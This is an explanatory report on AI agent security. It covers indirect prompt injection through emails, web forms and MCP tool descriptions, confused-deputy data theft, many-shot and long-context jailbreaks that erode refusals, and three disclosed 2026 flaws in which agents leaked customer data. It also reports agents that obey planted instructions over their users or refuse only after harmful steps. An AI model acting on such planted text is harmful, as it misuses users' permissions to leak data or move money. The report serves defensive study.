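# Long context windows and tool access as a security risk for AI agents, and the isolation of context between tasks and users

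## How does an agent read long inputs and use tools, and where is the security problem?

The programmer Simon Willison defines an AI agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file, searches the web, sends an email or runs code. People have adopted such agents quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and connects to files, mail, calendars and other accounts, came out in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2026. By then it also had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 46 of them high-severity or critical, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

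Many such faults are ordinary programming errors that a patch can fix. A problem that is harder to fix comes from the way agents read text. The developer's rules, the user's request and an email from a stranger all enter one sequence, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. A stranger's words can therefore influence what the agent does with the user's permissions, and material from one task can turn up in another.

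### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. Tokens include words, pieces of words, punctuation and spaces, according to the software vendor AI Toolbox, which takes the list from Google's documentation. A text therefore has more tokens than words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The context is the text the model has available at a given moment, and it consists of instructions, conversation, documents and tool results.

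By late 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation gives 1 million, and Google Cloud's *Long context* guide describes a million as standard for Gemini. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2* list the same sizes for the successors that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November.

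Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. If an ordinary email is 300 tokens long, a million-token context can hold more than 3,000 emails.

Documents share the context window with tool descriptions and everything the model has written so far. When a conversation nears the limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, a step developers call compaction. This lets an agent keep working on a task that takes far more tokens than its window holds.

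### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the runtime, does everything else. Pirch and colleagues describe the runtime's steps in order.

An agent's work starts with an event. This is usually a message from the user, but it can also be a timer or a signal from another program, so an agent can start work unattended. The runtime then assembles the system prompt, the block of text that opens the context. It combines the developer's description of the assistant and its rules, descriptions of the available tools, relevant notes the agent saved to persistent memory in earlier sessions, and the state of the current session. The system prompt and the user's request become the first two entries in a message list.

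The runtime passes this list to the model, which writes the next step. If the step is a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to use with it, the runtime runs the tool and appends the output to the list. Then it passes the whole list, now longer, to the model again. Write *M* for the list, *x* for what the model produces and *r* for the tool's result, and one turn of the loop is:

*x*ₜ = model(*M*ₜ), and then *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + [*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ]

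The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The user then gets an answer. Depending on the settings, the answer may show little or nothing of the intermediate calls and results, which can also contain sensitive data.

Under this formula, everything stays in the list unless compaction or some other deliberate pruning removes it. This matters for security because an email the agent opened at step 1 is still part of the input at step 30, when the model decides whether to send something and to whom.

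### A mailbox assistant

Suppose an assistant can read a mailbox, search the user's files and send email. The user, who buys parts for a small manufacturer, asks it to find out what a supplier wants to know about delivery dates, check the contract and reply. After three tool calls, the message list has eight entries.

| Entry | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: role and rules | The assistant's developer |
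| | System prompt: tool descriptions | The developer, or whoever supplies the tool |
| | System prompt: notes from memory | The model, in earlier sessions, from what it read then |
| 2 | The request about delivery dates | The user |
| 3 | Tool call: search the mailbox for the supplier's name | The model |
| 4 | Result: senders, subjects and opening lines of eleven emails | Eleven senders, most of them outside the company |
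| 5 | Tool call: open the latest email | The model |
| 6 | Result: the full email with the earlier thread below it | The supplier, and anyone else in the thread |
| 7 | Tool call: search the files for the contract | The model |
| 8 | Result: the contract and some internal notes on prices | The user's colleagues and, for the contract, the supplier |

The model will probably write a call to the email-sending tool next. The user wrote only one of the eight entries that shape this call.

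*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far the agent may trust them. It classes the system prompt and user request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control the environment they come from. In between are the model's training data and the collections of reference documents from which some agents retrieve passages. Most researchers trust these, but some attacks go through them.

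This is a sensible first approximation, but it slightly overstates how far the system prompt can be trusted. As the table shows, text at the top of the list may still have an untrustworthy author. Memory notes may derive from an email that the agent read last week, and tool descriptions may come from a third party. OpenClaw and similar agents also load "skills", written guides to carrying out a task, from marketplaces that offer over a million of them. Pirch and colleagues note that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

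### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The runtime does mark where each entry starts and ends, and what kind of entry it is. Why isn't that enough?

The marks that separate an agent's inputs are themselves part of the text. A conventional program receives different inputs through separate interfaces, and a value that arrives through the wrong one has no effect. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent manages all its inputs in a single context memory, with separators between them, and the model processes the result as one continuous sequence. Every token can affect how the model interprets the others through attention, a mechanism that assigns learned weights to different parts of the input. Training can teach a model to give more weight to the system prompt than to a tool result, but this is only a tendency, and a passage in an email can receive some of that weight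 if it resembles a genuine instruction closely enough.

Written warnings in the system prompt have the same problem. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined usually include such warnings, but these work only through the model's interpretation of them, so later text in the context can override them. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, a design that operating systems abandoned long ago. The four included IronClaw, whose developers made security a primary goal.

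A firm rule to ignore every instruction in a tool result would fail, however capable the model is, because users often want the agent to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and give as examples an agent that must follow a configuration file, or one whose next step depends on a condition it can only check along the way. The buyer's request is of this kind. She wants the assistant to answer whatever the supplier has asked, and the supplier's question is in entry 6. A model that disregarded all requests in entry 6 would be safe but couldn't do what she asked. It has to judge whether the user's request covers a particular demand in the email. Her request covers giving the supplier delivery dates, but surely not the internal notes on prices. There are many less clear cases where a human assistant would go and ask.

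### Prompt injection, from 2022 to 2023

The attack that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection. Willison named it in September 2022 after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname. A website can prevent SQL injection by sending its own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, so prompt injection can't be prevented in the same way.

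In the early cases, the attacker was the user. Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that a user's input could override the hidden instructions a developer had placed before it. This was a nuisance for developers, but the attacker was mostly limited to an application he was already using and the access he already had.

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker's instructions could sit in a web page, an email or a document, and take effect when an application built on a language model read it for someone else. The attacker no longer needs access to the application and only has to write something the application will read. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this paper as the starting point of the literature on this kind of attack, which researchers call indirect prompt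 injection. It is the form that matters most for agents, and "prompt injection" alone now usually means instructions planted in content the model reads, which the model follows as if they came from its user.

Research has moved in the same direction. Among 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, Wang and colleagues counted 17 on the direct form and 20 on the indirect one. In 30 of the 37, the attacker aimed to make the system do or produce something other than its task. In 27, the attack hid the planted text from human readers, and ten of those blended it into its surroundings, such as a log file or a large collection of documents. Blending suits a million-token window because people are unlikely to proofread 2,500 pages before giving them to an assistant.

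### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave this kind of failure its name. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file in the protected directory. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

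A confused deputy is a program whose authority is misused by someone who lacks that authority. Every permission check correctly passes, because the program is allowed to do what it does.

In the mailbox example, the assistant is the deputy. Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's account, and the email in entry 6 contains the attacker's instruction to send the price notes to another address. The attacker cannot open the buyer's files, but the assistant has just opened them. If the model follows the instruction, the runtime sends the message from the buyer's account with her permissions, and to the mail server it looks like any other message from her.

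Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to the request, so that whoever names a file must also hand over the right to write to it. This is hard to do for an agent because the model's tool call contains only a tool's name and some values, with no record of which entry in the list prompted it. The runtime therefore has no direct way to determine whether the buyer or the supplier prompted that email.

### Length, tools and separation

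Long contexts and tool access raise different security questions, and answering one of them does little to answer the others.

A longer input might make a model less likely to keep to its rules and refusals, though only experiments can show whether it does. Longer inputs also expose the model to more planted instructions, even if its resistance never weakens. If, for illustration, one email in a thousand carried a planted instruction, an assistant that read ten emails would have about a 1% chance of meeting at least one. An assistant that read 3,000 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Someone who measures only how well a model resists a single planted instruction will miss this added exposure.

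Tools determine how much harm a mistake can do. A model without tools that is misled by the supplier's email writes a bad summary, which the buyer may notice. If the model can send email, the same mistake can lead it to email the price notes to a stranger before the buyer has seen anything. The risk depends largely on the combination of tools and data. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is one agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

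Separation concerns where text from one source, task or user can reach another. The question applies whatever tools the agent has and however long its context is, since a short context can mix sources as badly as a long one.

Jing and colleagues survey work up to June 2026 and organize it by five boundaries where separation is needed.

| Boundary | What should hold there | How it could fail in the mailbox assistant |
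|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's input stays a request and gains no power over the developer's rules | A user talks the assistant out of its limits |
| Agent–tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | The description of an add-on tool biases the model towards using it |
| Agent–execution | Something can check, delay or block an action before it takes effect | The email goes out the moment the model writes the call |
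| Agent–agent | One agent's message is a contribution, never an order | A second agent that sorts the mail passes a planted instruction along |
| System–environment | Web pages, emails, documents and stored memory remain observations | The supplier's email redirects the assistant |

In the survey, each interface has a contract that limits trust, authority, capability and state (what the system may keep and reuse). A boundary fails only when text that crosses it gains more of these than the contract allows. The supplier's email, for example, may enter the context, but it may not gain the power to start a file transfer. When several boundaries fail in a row, the survey counts the earliest as the primary failure and the others as its spread. The theft of the price notes would begin at the system–environment boundary and spread to the agent–execution boundary.

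In practice the boundaries are less distinct. The supplier's email comes from the environment, but it reaches the model as the output of a tool, and Jing and colleagues also discuss hidden instructions in tool outputs under the agent–tool boundary. They acknowledge that their sorting takes judgement. They also find that benchmarks are fairly mature for the user–agent and system–environment boundaries, but that there is much less systematic work on checking actions, separating agents from one another and recovering after stored state has been corrupted.

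The map has no boundary between two users of the same system. Under the survey's rule, a leak from one customer's session into another's would have to count as a breach of the limits on state, at whichever interface it passed through.

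## Do a model's safety refusals hold as the context grows?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers have mostly tested these refusals on short prompts, although agents often work with tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the tests published so far, some models refuse less as the context grows, others refuse more, and a few barely change. Most newer models still refuse in a long context if the harmful request appears in full, but they do much worse when they have to infer the harmful aim.

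In most of these tests, the user makes the harmful request. An instruction planted in a long document is a different problem because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

### Many examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's behaviour changes as its prompt includes more examples of an assistant behaving badly. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful answers. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

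The rise followed a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response | *n* examples)] = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*P* is the probability the model assigns to a harmful response. The left side is the average of its negative logarithm, which falls towards zero as the response becomes certain. *C* sets how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and *K* is a lower limit that remains however many examples are added.

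Suppose *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero. The probability is then about 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. Someone who stopped testing at four examples would measure less than 2% and might call the model safe.

Anil and colleagues link this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changes to its weights. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, improved along curves of the same form. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from the examples, including harmful ones. Similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism, but if the mechanism is shared, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without damaging a skill users want.

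The formula also explains why safety training had only a limited effect. Both ordinary safety training and training on this specific kind of prompt raised *C* but left α roughly unchanged. With the illustrative α of 0.5, doubling *C* means an attacker needs four times as many examples. That increase is small compared with the growth in context windows, which held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A million-token window is 250 times as long.

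Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how much the warnings reduced the model's usefulness. Anthropic pointed out that a shorter context window would prevent the problem entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

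### Does length matter by itself?

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so these results can't show whether the examples or the length weakens the model's refusals. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attack success rate followed context length much more closely than the number of examples. The topic of the examples made little difference, and harmless examples were about as effective as harmful ones.

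That fits poorly with the in-context learning account, since a model that learns from examples should learn different things from harmful and harmless ones. One version of Llama 3.1 did behave as the account predicts before its developers trained it to follow instructions. After that training, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Training against the known danger of harmful examples may therefore have left the model vulnerable to harmless ones, though a single small model is weak evidence for this.

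The attack success rate didn't rise steadily with length or follow a power law, either. It typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the model's limit. Most of the prompts also opened with an instruction meant to weaken refusals. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, with some weakness near the limit. The study is good evidence that length changes how well an existing attack works, but weaker evidence that length alone defeats refusals. It used 50 harmful questions and mostly open Llama and Qwen models, which are now old.

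*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that long, harmless context can make several small or older models refuse less often.

### Agents with padded contexts

An agent that fails to refuse a harmful request can carry it out, while a chatbot can only produce text. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several calls to simulated tools, such as creating disinformation and posting it. The public test set has 44 tasks across eight categories of harm, and each task has four versions. The study used the easiest version, which names the first tool to call and gives step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would more likely come from the text added to lengthen the context than from the task. It also included harmless tasks for comparison.

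They then padded the context with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of four kinds: random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the category of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the model was supposed to ignore. The padding went either before the task, like a record of past interactions, or after it, like material that arrives later. In the mailbox example, every email and file enters the context after the buyer's request, so padding after the task is closer to how an agent works. But the padding came in one block, whereas real tool results arrive piece by piece.

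The main results are for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rise from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high throughout, with padding up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dip slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jump near the limit | Falls by 10 percentage points |
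| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fall from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls to zero |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast differ because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, the rate falls from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, it declines gradually to half its original level at the same length, which would be about 40%. The rate falls in both accounts, but the abstract's figure should not be quoted without the other.

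Random tokens are also a harsh and unusual test. GPT-4.1-nano scored better on the harmful tasks when the padding was coherent prose than when it was random tokens, and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. The kind of padding mattered little for Grok 4 Fast, whose performance changed abruptly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens in every case. Both models performed better when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models rarely have to connect an instruction to an action across such a large gap during training.

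### What a refusal rate can hide

GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusal rate from 5% to 40% may not be a gain in safety, because the model also lost half its performance on harmless tasks over the same range. A model may refuse because it has lost track of its task, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of these refusals. When they extended the padding to 800,000 tokens, the refusal rate fell while the model's abilities kept declining.

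Grok 4 Fast poses the opposite problem. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks in a short context and completes 15 of the other 20. In a long context, it refuses only 10 but is no longer capable enough to complete any of the rest, so it does less harm even though it refuses far less often. This is a poor kind of safety, because a later model might refuse just as rarely and still be capable at that length.

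DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most informative of the four models because it stayed fairly capable on harmless tasks, which makes its refusals easier to interpret. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often as the context grew, and its scores on harmful tasks rose. This is the study's clearest sign that longer context can weaken safety, though the effect was small.

A refusal can also come too late to prevent harm. An agent that declines after several tool calls may already have searched for a victim's address, opened private files or sent a message, and refusing the final step doesn't undo any of this. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came late, and that this share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Some late refusals are understandable, since a web search can look innocent until the next step reveals its purpose. But a single refusal rate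 doesn't distinguish late refusals from those made before the agent did anything.

More recent work evaluates the whole run. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested 13 models in long tool-using interactions and classified each run as a safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, excessive refusal or indeterminate. It also measures failures that follow a refusal. In some runs, the first unsafe act came only after several safe steps, so a test of the opening response would have missed it. Developers have begun to pay attention to timing too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in conversations than previous models did.

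The padded AgentHarm results have other limits. Hadeliya and colleagues tested no Claude models, and they reached three of the four models through an intermediary, so a provider's own filters may have caused some refusals. They used language models to judge which responses were refusals. GPT-5 often refused by proposing a harmless alternative, which the first judge missed, so for that model they switched to a stronger judge and adjusted its instructions.

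### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the padded AgentHarm test on 2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Public evidence therefore doesn't show how often these models refuse harmful agent tasks at 200,000 tokens of context, let alone a million.

The closest available evidence comes from a test without tools. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. They counted an answer as safe unless it fully carried out the request. When the request appeared word for word, the average share of safe answers was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then to 55%, so even a recent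 model can give fewer safe answers as the context grows.

The models gave far fewer safe answers when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered information. On average, 55% of their answers were safe with no added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Having to infer the aim reduced the share of safe answers more than the added text did, and nearly all of the decline from added text occurred by 16,000 tokens.

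Fu and colleagues used harmless versions of the same puzzles to test whether the models had simply failed to piece together the scattered information. At 64,000 tokens, the open model GPT-oss-20b solved 95% to 100% of them, so it could evidently combine the information, but it gave safe answers to only 40% to 53% of the harmful versions. More reasoning before the answer helped. For the larger GPT-oss-120b, the share of safe answers at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. The extra reasoning makes every request slower and more expensive, and even at high effort more than a third of the answers were unsafe.

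A model's refusals can also weaken over many messages from a persistent user. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe at the start, but roughly 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The simulated user's messages later became milder, but the models' responses did not become correspondingly safer. Earlier concessions were still in the context and may have influenced later responses. According to the paper, the results don't show that accumulated context was the only cause.

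### The dilution argument

One explanation for all this is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as the context grows. A 2,000-token system prompt is 20% of a 10,000-token context but 0.2% of a million-token one. In *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, Rivasseau (2025) notes that this share tends to zero and concludes that the model gives the system prompt proportionally less attention, which reduces its influence on the output. The paper offers no experiment to support this.

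*StateGate* (2026) is more careful and states the idea as an assumption. It assumes that the probability of a model following a given rule falls towards zero as the context grows, provided that the model has a fixed amount of attention and doesn't favour any position in the text. It then multiplies the probabilities for each rule. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, it follows all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This calculation shows how small lapses add up across a long policy, but it can't show whether lapses become more likely as the context grows.

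The arithmetic of token shares is correct. The trouble is the step from a share of tokens to a share of influence. Because attention weights are learned, a model can give some tokens far more weight than others. If each token of the system prompt receives *w* times the weight of an average token elsewhere, the system prompt's share of attention is

*sw* / (*sw* + *l* − *s*)

With *w* = 1, this is the share of tokens, which is 0.2% for the 2,000-token system prompt in the million-token context. With *w* = 100, the prompt gets 17% of the attention in that context and 96% in the 10,000-token one. With any fixed *w*, the share still approaches zero as the context grows. The weights vary across the many parts of the model that compute attention, and a few of these parts may determine the outcome, so even the share of attention is only a rough guide to influence.

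*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports the most direct test of dilution, although it tested safety filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers placed harmful passages in harmless text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. On average, detection fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, so that length grew without dilution, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore reduced detection in these filters more than length alone did.

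Even so, a harmful passage's share of the tokens is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. When length rose 128-fold, attention to the harmful passage fell only three- to fivefold in the six filters that Chen and colleagues examined. If token share determined influence, the filters should also have declined by similar amounts under the same dilution, but WildGuard-7B went from catching 86% of harmful passages to almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from 84% to 69%.

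A model can also keep following one rule from a document while increasingly breaking another. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read a policy early in a technical support session and later checked whether they still followed it. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it continued to include a required incident number 100% of the time. Both rules came from the same file, so dilution by token count would have affected them about equally. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules at any point in the session.

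Gamage nevertheless attributes the decline to diluted attention, and failures did increase with the number of tokens. But in the two models that also received neutral padding of similar length, the meaning of the added text accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. The experiment is weaker evidence about security than its subject suggests, because all the rules concerned formatting or wording. It did not test whether a ban on disclosing passwords would fade at the same rate. The models also read the policy as a file, so the results may not apply to rules in a system prompt.

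The evidence for an actual system prompt is modest. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a very small Qwen model with a system prompt instructing it to answer only in French. The share of its replies in French fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in the next seven. Artificially increasing the attention to the system prompt raised the share in the last three turns to between 90% and 96%. With 32 conversations in each condition, these differences are only trends, but they fit the view that attention to the system prompt matters and can decline gradually.

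Dilution also applies more naturally to written rules than to refusals. A developer's rule about customer data exists only as text in the context, whereas a model's tendency to refuse to help with fraud comes largely from training and is stored in its weights, where added text can't dilute it. Added text can still dilute the request that should trigger the refusal. But in the tests by Fu and colleagues, a request that made up a tiny part of 64,000 tokens still got a safe answer 95% of the time on average, which is hard to explain if a request's influence shrinks in proportion to its share of the tokens.

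Long runs can go wrong for reasons other than context length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured agents' success on ordinary tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third, and padding the context didn't make this decline significantly steeper. Compressing the context did, and each doubling then halved the odds. These results concern ability, so they don't settle what happens to refusals, but they suggest that shortening the context isn't a safe default remedy.

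Interruptions can also cause safety failures, even without an attacker. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that return to an earlier task and no longer apply a safety constraint set before the interruption. The failure occurred in all seven models tested, and its rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5. Similarly, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI changed a model's training after finding that the model retained instructions less reliably in long runs.

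Rivasseau proposes repeating the rules at regular intervals. A 100-token reminder every 5,000 tokens would keep the developer's share of the context at 2% or more, however long the context became. Gamage reports that repeating the rules in time did restore compliance. This doesn't prove the dilution argument, because repeating a rule also makes it more recent, which could explain the benefit equally well. When Anthropic tried reminders in long Claude conversations in September and October 2025, some users complained that they kept returning the chatbot to its standard personality. Rivasseau takes the complaints as a sign that the reminders worked.

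## How does tool access turn a misread document into a data breach?

A model's safety refusals give little protection against a planted instruction that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file or opening a link. Agents do both routinely, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse. The harm depends mostly on what the agent's tools can read, change and send.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel. An agent can send data out by email, but also by making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link, because the URL can contain the data.

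In his June 2025 essay, Willison listed 17 reports of such flaws in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

### The mailbox assistant with one capability removed

The buyer's assistant has all three capabilities. Removing any one of them blocks the simple theft of the price notes but leaves other risks.

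| Capability removed | What the attacker can no longer do | What can still go wrong | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant sees only the supplier's thread | Obtain the price notes | A false promise or a fraudulent message goes out from her account | The assistant can't check the contract |
| Untrusted content: it reads only her request and internal files | Reach the model by email | The model sends the notes to the wrong person by mistake | The assistant can't find out what the supplier asked |
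| Outbound channel: it writes drafts but can't send them | Receive the notes directly | She sends a draft that contains the notes or false terms | She has to check and send each reply herself |

These removals are harder than they look. A mailbox contains private data, so an assistant without file search could still forward a password-reset email, an example Willison gives. Internal sources can contain outside text, such as the supplier's part of the contract or the notes in persistent memory. Even an assistant that only writes drafts can leak data if the mail program automatically loads images in them.

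For this task, removing the assistant's ability to send email inconveniences the buyer least. She has to press send herself, but the assistant can still write the draft, which it couldn't do without the supplier's email or the contract. This protects her only if she checks the draft before sending it, including the recipient's address and any attachments.

### Damage without theft

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy something or redirect money needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can change something.

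Suppose the assistant could also delete emails and pay invoices. An instruction in the supplier's email could lead it to delete the thread where the two companies agreed on a price, or to pay a false invoice. Neither action requires sending the attacker private data or a reply, so an agent can be dangerous even if it lacks part of the trifecta. The buyer might recover a deleted thread from a backup, but she may never get a payment back, so a payment tool deserves more caution than a tool that moves messages between folders.

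People outside research laboratories are already trying this. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of harm, because a hidden instruction does nothing until an agent with a payment tool reads and follows it.

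### Why harmless tools become dangerous together

Each tool supplies some of the three capabilities, and the agent has all the capabilities that its tools supply between them. Write *P* for private data, *U* for untrusted content and *O* for an outbound channel. A tool that searches internal files supplies {*P*}. A tool that opens web pages supplies {*U*, *O*}, since strangers write the pages and every request goes to an outside server. An agent with both tools has

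{*P*} ∪ {*U*, *O*} = {*P*, *U*, *O*}

Neither tool alone could leak the price notes. With only the file search, the agent reads no outside instructions as long as the files contain only the company's own text, and with only the web tool, it has nothing secret to send. With both, it can read a planted instruction on a web page, find the notes and include them in a later web request.

A company that approves tools one at a time would approve both of these. Checking every pair soon becomes laborious, because 10 tools form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Checking whether the whole set supplies *P*, *U* and *O* is quicker. Classifying each tool correctly is harder, because a reviewer could easily list a web-page reader as read-only and overlook the requests it sends.

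The agent also doesn't have to use these capabilities at the same time. Tool results stay in the message list, so disconnecting the mailbox after the agent has read a planted instruction wouldn't remove the instruction from the context.

### Connectors and tool descriptions

Users can now put such combinations together themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A tool's supplier runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of available tools with a description of each. An agent that supports MCP can use tools from many suppliers without a custom connection to each.

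Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can close an outbound channel in its own product, but it can't control what else the user connects. A file search tool and a web reader may each be carefully built, but the user who connects them may be the only person in a position to notice the risk of combining them.

A single MCP server can sometimes give an agent all the access a data breach requires. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file. It could also read private code repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Willison points out that a stranger could therefore plant an instruction in an issue to make the agent fetch private data and publish it in a pull request.

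MCP gives attackers another way in, through tool descriptions. The model reads these to choose tools, so a description can influence it just as an email can. Microsoft (2025) warned in guidance on MCP that users usually don't see this text. The supplier of a hosted tool can also change its description after a user has approved a harmless version, which some researchers call a "rug pull".

A change to a tool's description can be hard to notice. The tool's name and visible summary may stay the same while the text that guides the model changes, and the agent may still appear to finish its task normally, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. The description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because the runtime puts the description in the context from the start. An agent that reads only internal documents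 can therefore still take in untrusted content through an add-on that seems to do very little.

Microsoft (2026) called MCP tools the fastest-growing part of the supply chain for agents, and its incident response team described an attack pattern that uses them. The post recommends Microsoft's own security products to defend against it. It explains the mechanism well, but a worked example can't show how often attackers use the pattern.

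### Three flaws disclosed in 2026

Researchers disclosed flaws in three widely known products between July and September 2026. Each flaw let an outsider use someone else's permissions.

| | Salesforce Agentforce | Azure DevOps | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Entry point | A public web form | Hidden text in a pull request | Another browser extension |
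| Permissions used | The agent's access to customer records | The developer's access across projects | The user's signed-in accounts |
| Data within reach | Company names, deal sizes and other customer data | Sensitive data in the developer's projects | Gmail, the latest Google Doc and the calendar |
| Fix | Complete by 21 September | Unclear | None as of 14 July |
| Real victims | None reported | None reported | None reported |

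Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Companies that use it can put a contact form on their public websites, and Salesforce saves each submission as a sales lead. The security company Zenity Labs found that an outsider without an account or a stolen password could submit a lead containing planted instructions. When an agent later processed the lead, it followed the instructions, queried the customer database and sent the results out, according to Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026).

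The agent had more access than it needed to process a lead. In Zenity's test environment, it could read both leads and accounts, the separate records that hold customer data, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. Zenity's researchers extracted only company names and deal sizes, but they noted that an attacker could have used the instructions to get any data the agent's query tool could reach.

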